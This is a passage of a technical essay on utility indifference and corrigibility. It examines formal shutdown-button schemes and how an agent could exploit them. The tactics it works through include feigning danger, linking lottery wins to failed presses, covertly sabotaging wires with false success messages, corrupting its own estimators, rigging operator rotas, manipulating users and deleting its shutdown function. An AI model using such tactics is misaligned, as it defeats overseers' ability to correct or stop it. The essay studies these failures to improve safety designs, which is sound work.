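A cruder form of indifference produces a similar incentive for a different reason. *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* describes an AI that gets 10 points for curing cancer, and also gets 10 if it fails and somebody blows it up. Its expected score from looking for a cure is 8. If it poses as a mad AI about to destroy the world, it has a 90% chance of getting itself blown up, for an expected score of 9, so it chooses to pose as a danger.

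Armstrong's formula removes this incentive. It makes an explosion worth whatever the AI could expect if the explosives had failed, instead of a fixed 10 points. If the AI had convincingly pretended to be mad, a failed explosion would leave it surrounded by frightened people who had just tried to kill it, and its chances of curing cancer would be poor. Pretending would therefore benefit the AI only if a failed explosion left it better off than honest work.

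Failed attempts may also have small side benefits. Another commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* imagined people telling an AI that they would never destroy it. The AI might then give everyone an off-switch, because people would be slightly happier if they felt in control, without taking into account that somebody was about to press one. An agent with compensation has no such false belief, but it plans in much the same way. If failed presses don't harm its goal, it has no reason to be careful about who has a button.

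Whether the agent prevents or provokes attempts therefore depends on how the value of a failed attempt compares with the value of no attempt. At the costs assumed above, it leaves the chance of an attempt alone only if a failed attempt is worth between 8 and about 10.8. Like the plain switch's safe band, this range narrows as those costs fall. With compensation, the designers no longer need to match the value of shutdown to the value of carrying on, but they need to match how people behave after a failed press to how they behave when nobody presses.

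An obvious repair is to compensate the agent for any effect it has on the chance of an attempt. *Translation counterfactual* states that if an AI's action raises the chance of a press from one half to three quarters, the AI should be indifferent to that change. In the running example, designers could keep the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, the chances under some default action, no matter what the agent does.

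This would remove the incentive to make attempts rarer or more common overall, but the agent could still choose when they happen. Suppose luck adds 2 to the agent's results half the time and subtracts 2 the other half. If the agent arranges to alarm people exactly when it has bad luck, worlds without an attempt are all lucky and worth 12, while failed attempts are all unlucky and worth 4. With the fixed weights, the plan scores 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6, up from 8.8. With the real chances, now one half each, it would score only 8.

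*Corrigibility through stratified indifference* makes the same objection using the example of an AI that has a lottery ticket and can influence whether humans choose u or v. Even if the AI is compensated at every action as if the chance of each choice had not changed, it can still gain by making the choice depend on the lottery result. Fixed weights therefore replace an incentive to change how often people try with an incentive to make their attempts coincide with bad luck.

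### Asking people not to react

If people carried on as normal after a failed press, a failed attempt would be worth 10, and the agent would have no reason to prepare for it or to change how often people try. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but rejects this as "both brittle and unrealistic".

The promise could help even if people didn't always keep it. Suppose they carry on as normal after half the failed presses and react as before after the other half. A failed attempt is then worth 8, which is just enough to stop the agent from giving up 0.5 to avert attempts. The agent would still use methods that required giving up less, and it would still gain from making people more likely to keep their promise. Persuading people to leave the agent alone after the button fails is the kind of manipulation that worried Taylor, even if they have already agreed to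 do so.

Humans would almost never have to keep the promise not to react if a press could fail only through an event with a probability of one in a billion, but real buttons also fail because wires break or somebody tampers with them. People at the button can't easily tell which kind of failure has occurred, and a rule against reacting would leave them helpless in the cases where they most need another way to stop the agent. They could agree to hold back only when a trusted device confirmed that the rare event had occurred, but the arrangement would then depend on the agent being unable to influence that device.

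People could also promise the agent enough resources after a failed press to make up the missing 4. In the comments on his original proposal, Armstrong explained that the agent counts a reward promised for the rare outcome in full, even if the common outcome occurs, and ignores a reward promised for the common outcome. People would almost never have to hand over the resources, so their expected loss would be close to zero.

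They would have to get the amount right, though, because too small a reward would leave the agent with a reason to avert attempts and too large a reward would give it a reason to provoke them. The right amount would also change with the agent's prospects, and compensation was supposed to remove that difficulty. The agent would also have to expect extra resources from people who had just failed to shut it down, which is even less believable than a promise to do nothing.

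### Compensating a whole series of changes

People are likely to press again after a failed press. In the 2015 version of the scheme, a later signal can't change the agent's goal once the first has failed, so the agent has to account for what people do when repeated presses don't work. A more natural design would let later presses work and compensate the agent for each of them.

In *Indifference*, Armstrong (2019) described a version of this that he developed with Henrik Åslund. He argued that people need to be able to change an agent's goals more than once, since they are unlikely to get the goals right in two tries. In the formalism, a set of switches, always visible to every agent, determines which reward function each agent should have at any moment. A reward function is like a utility function, except that the agent collects its score step by step.

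When the agent's reward function changes, the agent receives a corrective reward that makes up the difference between what it could expect by keeping the old function and what it can expect under the new one. Armstrong proved that an agent compensated this way at every step acts as if its current reward function will never change again. People can therefore change its goal as often as they like without giving it a reason to resist.

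The formalism also covers several agents at once, because an agent that is indifferent to its own interruption may still care about another agent's. Armstrong's example is a pair of self-driving cars training for a race on a track where ice sometimes forms. If a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely and compensates it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice, which it won't meet in the real race. The second car discovers that it can force its rival onto the ice. It normally has a 40% chance of winning but is certain to win if the controller brakes the other car, so it benefits from provoking humans into interrupting its rival.

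The corrective rewards remove the incentive by giving the braked car 0.6 and taking 0.6 from its rival, so neither car gains or loses from the interruption. In the comments, David Manheim objected that this assumes away several hard problems. The designers have to know a lot about every agent to calculate the rewards, and a new agent that joins later could break the arrangement. Armstrong had already replied to an earlier comment that ordinary indifference does what it is designed to do, and that indifference to the interruption of other agents needs a separate design.

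That reply also applies to failed presses, because a second press changes one of the listed switches and the agent gets compensation for it. Bombs and unplugging are different because they damage the agent's prospects without changing its reward function.

The race example makes this difference hard to see. When Armstrong gives the braked car 0.6, he assumes it would have kept its normal chance of winning if its reward function had stayed the same, which treats the braking as part of the change of goal. But if a human is physically holding the brakes, the car will lose whichever reward function it has. Similarly, an agent without electricity can expect very little under its old goal or its new one, so the difference between them can't make up for the loss of power, and adding a switch labelled "unplugged" to the list wouldn't help.

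Designers could instead treat the plug as Armstrong treated the explosives in 2010, and give it a rare failure event. The agent would then plan for a world in which both the button and the plug fail, and it would care about what people tried next. Each time the designers cover another safeguard this way, the agent still cares about the next one they haven't covered.

Covering only some of the possible reactions can even strengthen the incentive to prevent the others. Suppose that after a failed press, people give up a quarter of the time, use force a quarter of the time and press again half the time. Giving up is worth 10 to the agent, force is worth 4, and a second press without compensation is worth 5, so a failed attempt is still worth 6 on average. The agent would sacrifice up to 0.3 × 0.25 × (10 − 4) = 0.45 utility to make force as harmless to it as people giving up.

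Compensation can also be added for a second press. The agent then scores that press by what would happen if it kept its old goal anyway, including how its makers would react. (Armstrong leaves open how an agent should work out such counterfactuals.) If people are equally likely to give up or to use force, a second press counts for 7, and a failed first press also comes to 7 on average. The value of the agent's plan rises from 8.8 to 9.1, and it has less reason to avert attempts. But half of all second presses now count as if they ended in force, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.9 to prevent force, twice as much as without the extra compensation.

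## Incentives to choose which attempts fail

So far the agent has had no control over the failure event. If it could change only the probability of failure, ε, it would gain nothing, because ε drops out of the value of a plan. The plan in the running example scores 8.8 however often presses fail, so loosening the wire behind the button would not by itself help the agent.

In that example, a failed attempt is worth 6 on average, but the agent can raise this average by choosing which attempts fail. Suppose a failed attempt is worth 8 to u if the agent had good luck beforehand and 4 if it had bad luck, with each equally likely. If the agent makes sure that only lucky attempts fail, a failed attempt is worth 8 and the plan scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. One way to do this is to prevent the failures that would have followed bad luck. That halves the failure rate, so an engineer monitoring the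 button would think it was becoming more reliable.

An AI gains nothing by choosing when an attempt happens, but it can gain by choosing which attempts fail. In the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, one reader imagines an AI that builds a helper and goes to sleep. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, each good for one paperclip, and can press the button itself. If it presses only when it gets 5 units or fewer, the pressed cases are worth 3 on average and the unpressed cases 8. The overall average is 5.5, the same as if it never pressed. If the helper instead presses every time and makes the press fail only when it has 10 units, the plan scores 10, provided that the compensation for a successful press is the average value over all failed attempts.

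### A lottery ticket wired to the button

Fallenstein described the extreme case, in which the agent controls both the attempt and the failure. To use made-up numbers, the agent could buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and a prize worth 1000 under u. It then makes sure that somebody presses the button, and builds a device that blocks the change of goal only if the ticket wins.

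Attempts now fail only when the ticket wins, so E[u | T, F] is 1000. Compensation raises every successful change to the same value, so the plan scores 1000, although the ticket is worth only 1 on average. In 999 cases out of 1000, the agent loses the lottery and its goal changes to v.

The agent has tied the ticket's winning to the event that sets the compensation, without making the ticket any more likely to win. Arbital describes a similar trick, which uses the button instead of the failure event, as a way to "shunt" the probability of a bad outcome out of the worlds the agent cares about.

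Bayes' rule gives the size of the distortion. For any history h up to the moment of the signal,

P(h | T, F) = P(h | T) · P(F | T, h) / P(F | T).

The last fraction is the factor by which the agent overweights that history when it plans for an attempt. With the device, the probability of failure is 1 after a win and 1/1000 overall, so the agent overweights a win by a factor of 1000.

Much weaker control is enough if failures are rare. Suppose the signal normally fails once in a billion times, and the agent can only raise this to once in a million when its ticket wins. The overall failure rate then rises from one in a billion to about two in a billion, which nobody would notice. But half of all failures now come with a winning ticket, so the agent values the ticket at about 500. Making failure extremely rare, as Armstrong recommended, therefore makes the scheme more sensitive to slight interference.

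### Comparing worlds with the same history

Fallenstein's formula averages u over all failed attempts a plan could lead to. Armstrong's 2010 report compares a successful change only with failures that share its history up to the random event, and this makes a large difference to the lottery scheme.

When the ticket loses, the device always lets the change through, so no failed attempt shares that history. The rule then has no failures to average over and must divide zero by zero, the problem Armstrong warned about. When the ticket wins, the change never goes through, so no compensation is due. The rule therefore gives the winning ticket its fair contribution of 1 but assigns no value to the other 999 cases in 1000.

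So the agent doesn't get its 1000, but what it does get depends on how the programmers handle the missing number. If v is worth 4 after a successful change, three natural choices give these results:

| What the code does when no failure shares the history | Value of a successful change | Score of the lottery plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the missing average to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves out the compensation | 4 | about 5 |
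| Uses the average over all failed attempts | 1000 | 1000 |

The first choice looks right only because a losing ticket is worth 0 here. For an agent that loses a point for every accident, 0 is the best possible score, so it would gain by making sure that attempts could never fail. The second choice brings back the plain switch. The third, which a programmer might use when a group is empty, fully restores Fallenstein's exploit.

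A better repair is to keep a small chance of failure in every history, for instance by placing a quantum element after anything the agent could build. The comparison is then well defined, even if the chance of failure after a losing draw is only one in a trillion. A failed attempt with a losing ticket is worth 0, so a successful change with a losing ticket also counts for 0, and the plan scores 1. Fallenstein's formula would still give the plan almost 1000, because nearly all failures would come with a winning ticket.

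This protection also depends on what counts as the same history. If worlds that the agent can't tell apart are grouped together, the agent can put the lottery draw and the device in a sealed box. Winning and losing worlds then fall into one group, all or nearly all of the failures in that group have a winning ticket, and the plan scores about 1000 again. Armstrong's 2015 formula has this weakness if the agent evaluates it using only what it knows at the moment of the change, which gives the agent a reason not to look at the ticket.

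In practice the agent would have to rely on Armstrong's lemma about pooling histories that it can't yet tell apart. The match within a single history doesn't require the random event to be independent of everything before it, but the proof of the lemma does. The lottery device removes that independence, so the proof doesn't apply to the version of the rule that people could actually use.

### What independence demands

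Fallenstein blocked the scheme by assuming that the failure event is independent of the agent's actions and of everything else the agent observes. Under this assumption, Fallenstein saw no way to build an infinite improbability drive, but wasn't sure whether anyone could prove it impossible.

Taken literally, the assumption is too strong for a try-but-fail world. If people tear out cables after a press fails, then failure and torn cables go together, and the agent observes both. The weaker condition in Armstrong's lemma is more plausible. It requires only that for every plan, and every history h up to the signal,

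P(F | T, h) = ε.

The overweighting factor is then 1 for every history, so P(h | T, F) equals P(h | T). Adding the worlds without an attempt gives

P(not T) · P(h | not T) + P(T) · P(h | T) = P(h).

The agent therefore plans with the true odds of everything that happens before the signal, and a ticket drawn by then is worth 1 to it. This rules out incentives that depend on linking earlier chance events to the failure event. People still react to a failure as they did before, so the agent still has incentives to manage those reactions.

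An agent that can't change the failure rate may still be able to choose which attempts fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its expected probability, given any history, is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Suppose random noise blocks one signal in a thousand, and the agent can interfere only by permanently replacing the noise with a lottery that has the same odds. No policy changes the probability of a block, so the event is unriggable. But the agent can buy a ticket for that lottery, so that every failure coincides with a win. The paper mentions a stronger property, "uninfluenceable", which its default-policy construction has.

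A discussion under *The best value indifference method so far*, a post on a later repair, concerns the same distinction. Biasing an event shifts its probability, while influencing it without bias means swapping it for another event with the same average. One commenter points out that a robot could influence a button press without biasing it by flipping a coin to decide whether to press, but that nobody can influence a quantum event, with or without bias. The reply agrees and classes the causal counterfactual, the scheme with rare quantum events, as both unbiased and uninfluenceable.

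That is true of the quantum event, but a real attempt depends on much more. Somebody has to decide to act, find the right console, enter the right command and send it down a cable to a machine that accepts it, and the agent may influence any of these steps.

The agent may be able to influence which attempts fail without touching the equipment, in which case an audit of the button, the wire and the code would find nothing wrong. Suppose one operator botches one attempt in a hundred and a more careful colleague botches one in a thousand. The agent draws up the work rota, and it puts the careless operator on duty after good luck and the careful one on duty after bad luck. Ten of every eleven failures then follow good luck. If failed attempts are worth 8 after good luck and 4 after bad luck, their average value rises from 6 to about 7.6, and the plan's score rises from 8.8 to about 9.3.

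### Which failures count

How much this matters depends on the definition of F. Suppose the quantum element blocks one signal in a billion, while broken wires and operator errors stop one attempt in a thousand. If F covers every case in which people tried to change the goal and the agent still has u, then only about one failure in a million comes from the quantum element. The compensation then depends almost entirely on ordinary faults, including faults the agent has caused, rather than on the random event the designers chose.

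If F covers only blocks by the quantum element, ordinary faults no longer set the standard of comparison. When a wire breaks, the case doesn't count as F, and the agent keeps u and receives no compensation. An attempt in which the wire doesn't break is worth 6 to the agent. If the agent can cut the wire and send back a false message that the change went through, people may carry on as normal, which makes the attempt worth 10. The agent gains 4 each time it does this, so it has a reason to sabotage every attempt it can.

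Under the broad definition, the agent still has an incentive to cut the wire, but it needs to do so less often. A few well-chosen acts of sabotage set the value of all attempts, so the agent can let most changes go through. Under the narrow definition, it benefits only from the attempts it sabotages. An agent with the narrow definition might therefore resist more changes, even though its compensation is harder to corrupt.

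If the compensation averages over different histories, the narrow definition doesn't completely defeat the lottery scheme either. Suppose the agent cuts the wire whenever its ticket wins. The winning cases contribute 0.001 × 1000 = 1 to the expected score. In the losing cases the change succeeds, and each counts for the ticket's average value under a quantum block, which is also 1. The plan therefore scores about 2 instead of 1. Comparing worlds with the same history removes this last gain, because a successful change with a losing ticket then counts for 0.

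Designers who use the narrow definition still have to protect the wire by other means, because indifference to the quantum event gives the agent no reason to avoid tampering with the rest of the channel.

### Distorting the estimates

An agent with no influence over the channel may still be able to tamper with the calculation of the compensation, E[u | T, F] − E[v | T, not F], because both terms have to be estimated.

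Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that indifference methods use the agent's own probabilities, even where these differ from the true ones. Otherwise the estimate subtracted for v doesn't cancel the agent's own expectation of v. Suppose the agent expects 4 from v and 6 from a failed attempt, but an outside calculator estimates 5 for v. A successful change then counts for 4 − 5 + 6 = 5, which is less than 6, so the agent wants the attempt to fail.

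But using the agent's own estimates gives it a reason to corrupt them. Suppose the running agent can rewire itself so that, when the change comes, it will estimate 20 for u after a failed attempt and 0 for v after a successful one. Its compensation will then be 20 instead of 2. For now, it still accurately estimates that v will be worth 4, so it values a successful change at 24 and the plan at about 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 24 = 14.2. The agent now also has a strong reason to provoke attempts and make sure they succeed.

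*Example of double indifference* works through a case with a coin. The agent's first utility function, u, is worth 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and its new one, v, is the reverse. The agent thinks the coin is fair, so both have an expected value of 0.5 and the compensation is zero. Before its goal changes, it can switch to an estimator that is certain of heads. Under that estimator, u has an expected value of 1 and v of 0, so the compensation is 1. The agent still expects 0.5 from v, so it expects a total of 1.5 if it deceives its future self and 0.5 if it stays accurate.

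The example then adds a bet on tails after the change, to test whether losses from bad decisions would deter the agent from making itself certain of heads. Suppose the bet costs 1 and pays 3. An accurate agent accepts it and gains 0.5 on average under either goal, which brings its total to 1. An agent that is certain of heads declines the bet and still gets 1.5. The agent would keep its accurate estimates only if the decisions that depended on them were worth more than the extra compensation.

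### A second layer of compensation

Armstrong's first version of a second layer, *Double Corrigibility*, paid an agent that changed its estimator the compensation it could have expected with the old one, minus what it could expect with the new one. This removes the reward for self-deception, but it goes wrong when a new estimator would improve the agent's decisions. Writing ρ for the present estimator and ρ′ for the new one, a successful change then counts for

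E_ρ[v | ρ′] + E_ρ[u | ρ] − E_ρ[v | ρ].

Only the first term depends on the new estimator, so while the agent was still supposed to be pursuing u, it would choose the estimator that best served v.

*Double indifference is better indifference* replaced this with a payment equal to the compensation as ρ would calculate it, minus the compensation as ρ′ will calculate it. Both terms are calculated on the assumption that the agent will make its decisions with ρ′. After terms cancel, the agent values a successful change at E_ρ[u | ρ′]. It therefore uses its current estimator to judge how well a new one would serve u.

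The table below gives the results for the coin example with the bet. The last row adds an estimator that predicts the coin correctly 99 times in 100 and wrongly predicts heads the other time.

| Estimator | Expected v | Ordinary compensation | Second payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the accurate one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain of heads | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Predicts the coin | 1.48 | 0.02 | −0.02 | **1.48** |

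Without the second payment, an estimator that always predicts heads would score 1.5, the same as one that predicts almost perfectly. With the payment, the agent protects its estimator from damage but still adopts a better one, even if the better one is slightly biased towards heads. Without the bet, the agent has no reason to damage or protect its estimator, because no later decision depends on it.

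The agent can still exploit a loophole by becoming certain of heads for a short time and then switching back before it has to decide anything. While it is certain of heads, it expects to lose 1 in compensation by switching back, so the second compensatory reward gives it 1 for doing so. The agent therefore gains reward just by switching back and forth. *Example of double indifference* closes the loophole by subtracting from each compensatory reward all the later rewards of the same kind that the agent expects. This definition is recursive but not circular, because each reward depends only on later ones. The sums still have to converge, and Armstrong left a full treatment of that for later.

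The method also requires the estimator to assess its own future performance and that of any possible replacement, which is difficult. *Double Corrigibility* notes that this sort of compensation removes only the advantages the agent can work out with its current estimator.

### When one layer is enough

The second payment is unnecessary for some agents. Armstrong calls a series of estimators *sequentially unbiased* if, for any earlier estimator i, any later estimator j and any quantity X,

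E_i[E_j[X]] = E_i[X].

An agent that learns only by updating correctly on evidence meets this condition. If it expects to find out how a fair coin will land, it expects heads and tails equally often, so its average later estimate is still one half. The estimator that is certain of heads does not meet the condition, because its estimate will be 1 whatever happens.

The proof starts with a single change of estimator, from i to j. If the agent makes this change, it expects its later compensation to be the average of E_j[u | T, F] − E_j[v | T, not F]. Unbiasedness lets it replace each later estimate with its present one, so the expected compensation is what estimator i would have calculated, given that j makes the decisions. The second payment is therefore zero. The result extends to a series of changes by working backwards from the last to the first, again provided that the sums converge.

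The condition describes how the agent's estimates change but doesn't by itself prevent other changes. An agent that can rewrite its own estimator can pick a biased one, and ordinary compensation gives it a reason to. Designers would have to limit the agent to unbiased changes or add the second layer.

Neither remedy deals with the lottery device. An agent that seals the draw in a box never distorts an estimate. It correctly believes that its ticket will probably lose and that, if the change fails, the ticket has almost certainly won. The second belief sets the compensation at about 1000, and it is true because of how the agent built the device.

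## Bets against a successful change, and neglect of what follows it

Even an agent that cannot choose which attempts fail gives no weight to what happens after a successful change. It therefore accepts bets it is almost sure to lose, and does nothing for the goal that will replace its own.

### The deal with the businessperson

In Fallenstein's example of a bad bet, the agent makes a deal with a businessperson and promises to have its own button pressed. If the change of goal then goes through, the agent hands over everything it owns. If the random event blocks the change, the businessperson hands over everything they own, which is ten times as much. The businessperson puts the chance of a block at one in 10^100 and gladly agrees, and the agent loses all its money.

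The agent offers this bet because it raises the value of the plan. Once a press is certain, P(T) is 1 and the plan's value is E[u | T, F]. Suppose the agent's assets are worth 10 to u and nothing else matters. The bet raises the plan's value from 10 to 110, because the agent owns 110 after a failed attempt. The agent pays only after a successful change, and compensation raises the value of that outcome to 110 as well.

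If the agent stakes all its assets to win an amount W, the plan scores 10 + W. This is more than 10 for any W above zero, so the agent would stake everything to win a penny, whatever the odds. An ordinary gambler who staked 10 on an event of probability ε would want to win about 10/ε.

Making the failure event independent of everything before it doesn't prevent the deal, because the bet links that event to what happens afterwards. Designers can't require later events to be independent of the failure event, because whether the agent's goal changes is a later event.

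A large enough bet also gives the agent a reason to bring about an attempt. In the running example, the outcome is worth 10 without an attempt and 6 after a failed one. If the agent accepts a bet that pays W after a failed attempt and otherwise leaves people alone, its plan scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (6 + W) = 8.8 + 0.3W. If it also ensures that somebody presses the button, the plan scores 6 + W, which is higher when W is above 4 (ignoring any effort needed to arrange the press). The bet then gives the agent an incentive to cause a press, which the third requirement forbids.

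### Betting on the button itself

The problem that Taylor calls "bad bets" concerns bets on whether the button goes down, which most people would find easier to price than bets on a quantum event. Because the die overrides any force on the button in the worlds her agent cares about, the agent bets as if the button's state had nothing to do with what people intend or do. Taylor points out that a nearby agent with conventional beliefs could exploit this.

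Suppose the agent gives equal weight to u and v, and money is worth the same to it under both. When somebody reaches for the button, the agent will bet at even odds that the button stays up, and it will almost certainly lose. The next day, when nobody is near the button, the agent will bet at even odds that the button goes down, and it will lose again. If v only rewards shutting down, losing money may not lower the agent's score under v, in which case the agent will stake any amount on the button staying up. The same is true if q is close to 1, as in Armstrong's scheme, because worlds where the button goes down then have almost no weight.

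### Whether bad bets are dangerous

If v only tells the agent to stop, the bets may look merely wasteful, since the agent doesn't need money to shut down, though its owners would still have lost the money. If v is a corrected goal that the agent is supposed to pursue for years, the agent ends up with the right goal but no resources to pursue it.

The agent's assets might also include computing power, machinery or access to other systems. Anyone who understood the design could obtain these by offering a bet, and the makers could not choose who did. A cautious businessperson might worry that the agent would refuse to pay once it had v, and so might ask it to put its assets out of its own reach beforehand. The agent would agree, because this lowers its score only if it affects what happens without an attempt or after a failed one. The businessperson would then profit from a successful change,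 and so would have a reason to persuade people to press the button.

Makers could stop the businessperson by requiring approval for large transfers, but the agent can make much the same bet without a counterparty. Shortly before a change that is almost certain to succeed, it could trade equipment useful under any goal for equipment useful only for u. The preparations for failed presses described earlier are also bets of this kind. The problem is therefore more serious than wasted money, because it affects ordinary decisions that no rule against gambling would cover.

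### No reason to prepare for the new goal

In his 2015 paper, Armstrong proved that an agent whose utility function is about to change from u to v is indifferent between actions that change only how well it will do under v, because v cancels out.

In the running example, v is worth 4 after a successful change and the compensation is 2. Suppose the agent can burn down a warehouse that it would need under v. This would lower v from 4 to −1000 and raise u after a failed attempt by 0.01. The compensation then rises to 1006.01, so a successful change counts for 6.01 instead of 6, and the agent burns down the warehouse. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain now. He called this a feature of the setup, not a bug, because indifference requires it, but conceded that it might still be undesirable.

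Soares and colleagues proved a similar result for their own formula. If one action is even slightly better than another under u, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is under v. In their example, an agent starting a construction project has to write the software that will control the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't spend even a moment of computing time on this, although v heavily penalises machines that keep running after a press.

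The same paper says, without a derivation, that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles. This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's paper from the same year. In a footnote there, he wrote that under indifference the agent might not be motivated to preserve the infrastructure that updates its values, and might create subagents that lack it. He suggested that a small tweak might resolve both problems. The formula supports the footnote, because v also drops out of a plan's value in his version.

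Armstrong's version could even be worse in one respect. If the machines have their own receivers, which still work when the quantum element blocks the signal to the agent, they would stop after a failed attempt while the agent still had u. That might lower the value of a failed attempt from 6 to 5. With a 0.3 chance of an attempt, obedient machines would lower the plan's score by 0.3, so the agent would give up anything less than that to build machines that ignore the button. The formula of Soares and colleagues doesn't create this incentive, because their agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Designers could remove the incentive from Armstrong's version by sending every signal through the same quantum element, but the agent would still have no reason to give the machines receivers.

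### Buttons, commands and the people who give them

The agent doesn't look after its own button either. Armstrong noted that it may dismantle the button if it needs raw materials, and concluded that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder form of indifference and similarly notes that the agent might gain slightly by using the button's parts or computing power for something else.

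Another of Armstrong's lemmas is that an agent that will soon receive one of two new goals, and can influence which one without raising or lowering u, is indifferent between them. So if its makers mean to send v and a typing error turns it into something else, the agent has no reason to point out the mistake, even if it notices.

A reader of *Proper value learning through indifference*, a forum post that presents an early version of the formula, objected that the agent wouldn't resist a saboteur or an accident. The reply was that the agent resists every change except those made through the process its designers specified, such as certain conversations with certain people. That protects the agent against someone who overwrites its memory directly. But if an intruder steals the programmers' passwords and uses the approved process, the agent receives compensation as usual, so it has no reason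 to help keep the passwords safe.

The shutdown mechanism also includes the people who decide whether to press the button. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give an example of a user who wants the system to shut down half the time and asks it to exactly when they want this, unless the system manipulates them. Manipulating the user lets the system do slightly better at its normal task, so it manipulates them and then obeys whatever instruction they give. As a result, the user sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need, and on average they end up worse off than if the system had simply shut down. A system using Taylor's scheme makes the same choice in this example.

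### The minus sign in front of v

In an objection described on Arbital, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein trace the neglect to one term in the formula. The compensation, which Arbital calls an offset, subtracts what the agent can expect under v, so v appears in it with a minus sign. They find the minus sign suspicious in itself, on the principle that designers should never put one in front of a utility function.

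The problem arises when the agent makes several decisions in a row and recalculates the offset as its prospects change. The designers must then choose between two bad options.

One option is to let the agent judge the future by its current offset. Suppose in the morning it expects 6 under u and 4 under v, so the offset is 2. If a machine breaks at noon and u falls to 1, the offset becomes −3 and a press is worth 1, the same as carrying on. But by the morning's offset, a press after the breakdown would be worth 4 + 2 = 6. In the morning, the agent would therefore want someone to press the button if the machine breaks, but at noon it wouldn't care. Arbital calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent because it disapproves of how its later self will choose, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself if it can.

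The other option is to have the agent take its future offsets into account when it plans. It then stays consistent, but any loss it causes in v raises the bonus it expects by the same amount, so it behaves as if u were its whole utility function. Armstrong's 2015 formula has this effect, which is why the agent burns down the warehouse.

Arbital concludes that a self-modifying AI of the second kind won't keep its shutdown function. The agent may be indifferent to keeping it, because deleting it makes every attempt fail, and a failed attempt already counts for as much as a successful one. But the function takes up memory, and saving that memory is reason enough to delete it. In his 2010 report, Armstrong expected an AI that rewrites itself to keep the rescaling unless it had some special reason not to. By this argument, even a trivial saving would be such a reason.

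Designers can't simply remove the minus sign, however. *Proper value learning through indifference* gives the example of a person who donates £10 a day to a malaria charity and considers Oxfam a tenth as good. This person should be willing to give the money to Oxfam instead if somebody else gives the malaria charity £9. The old values alone determine this compensation. But an agent whose goal has changed judges outcomes by its new goal. If its new utility v is its old utility u plus 10, the change doesn't affect its behaviour, yet the agent gains 10 by changing and would sacrifice up to 10 to make the change happen. If v is u minus 10, the agent resists the change.

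Armstrong's formula subtracts the expected value of v to cancel this meaningless 10. A real loss of 10 under v shifts the expected value in the same way, so the formula cancels that too. Fixing the subtracted term in advance wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the designers set it at 4 and the agent then raised v to 9. A successful attempt would count for 9 − 4 + 6 = 11, more than the 10 for no attempt, so the agent would have a reason to provoke one.

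### Which requirement fails

Neglect violates the fourth requirement, which concerns subagents and successors. The first requirement is met only in a narrow sense, since the original agent shuts down but its machines may keep running. None of the five requirements covers the warehouse, because none requires the agent to leave the world in a good state for v.

Soares and colleagues argue that the failure is hard to avoid because the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. An agent that acts exactly like a u-maximiser until somebody presses the button must take every small gain in u, including those that make a later shutdown impossible. So a corrigible agent has to give up some u, and it is hard to decide how much. Telling it to put preserving shutdown above everything else won't work, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Some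 later designs add a term to preserve the ability to shut down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a penalty, and Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes access to the switch a separate part of the utility function.

Giving v a fixed weight is another way to make the agent pay for obedience. Carey and Everitt compare the formula of Soares and colleagues with Taylor's scheme, which they call causal indifference, in a model where shutdown counts as complete only when all subagents have stopped too. For the first, their proof has to assume that the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it did beforehand to maximise u. For Taylor's scheme, it is enough that some obedient plan exists at the start. The agent gives weight to a world in which the button is down, so a large enough penalty for failing to shut down stops it from building disobedient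 machines. (Both proofs also assume that an indifferent agent leaves people able to recognise when they should ask for a shutdown.)

The fixed weight that prevents neglect also causes Taylor's bad bets, because it stays the same however likely a button press is. If the weight followed the agent's own estimate of that likelihood, the agent would stop accepting those bets. But it would also stop preparing for shutdown altogether if it wrongly became certain that nobody would press the button.

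## Two other standards of comparison: no attempt, and the humans' choice

Taylor's bad bets and the campaign against failed presses both arise because the agent plans for worlds that almost never happen. At the end of *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, she wrote that a form of indifference without such rare events would be better, though she was quite unsure whether one exists. The simplest candidate drops the failed attempt and sets the compensation by what happens when nobody tries to change the goal. Another candidate, which Armstrong proposed because of the try-but-fail world, is based on what humans would have chosen if the agent had taken a default action.

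### Comparing with worlds where nobody tries

Soares and colleagues compare a change of goal with no attempt at all. In the notation used here, their agent receives the following compensation when its goal changes, with both terms calculated for the action it has already taken:

E[u | not T] − E[v | T].

Their model has no failure event, so every attempt succeeds. Worlds without an attempt contribute P(not T) · E[u | not T] to the value of a plan. In worlds with an attempt, the expected value of v cancels and leaves E[u | not T], so they contribute P(T) · E[u | not T]. The two probabilities add up to 1, and the plan is worth

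E[u | not T].

In the running example, the agent now scores 10, however likely an attempt is. If it gives up 0.5 to avert attempts or to prepare for failed ones, its score drops to 9.5, so it does neither. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent won't sacrifice any u just to change the probability of a press.

The agent also weights the try-but-fail world only by its probability, including the chance that people may panic or use force after a failure. Suppose that presses can fail after all, one time in a billion, and that a failed attempt is still worth 6. A plan with a 0.3 chance of an attempt then scores about a billionth less than 10.

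Even without any trickery, this formula has a drawback. Unlike Armstrong's, it doesn't make the agent indifferent to whether the signal gets through. A successful attempt is worth 10 and a failed one 6, so the agent would prefer attempts to succeed, which suits its makers. But in the earlier case where nobody notices the failure, a failed attempt is worth 14, so the agent would sabotage every attempt it could.

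### The infinite improbability drive

The larger fault is that E[u | not T] averages u over the worlds where people leave the agent alone, and the agent can influence which worlds those are.

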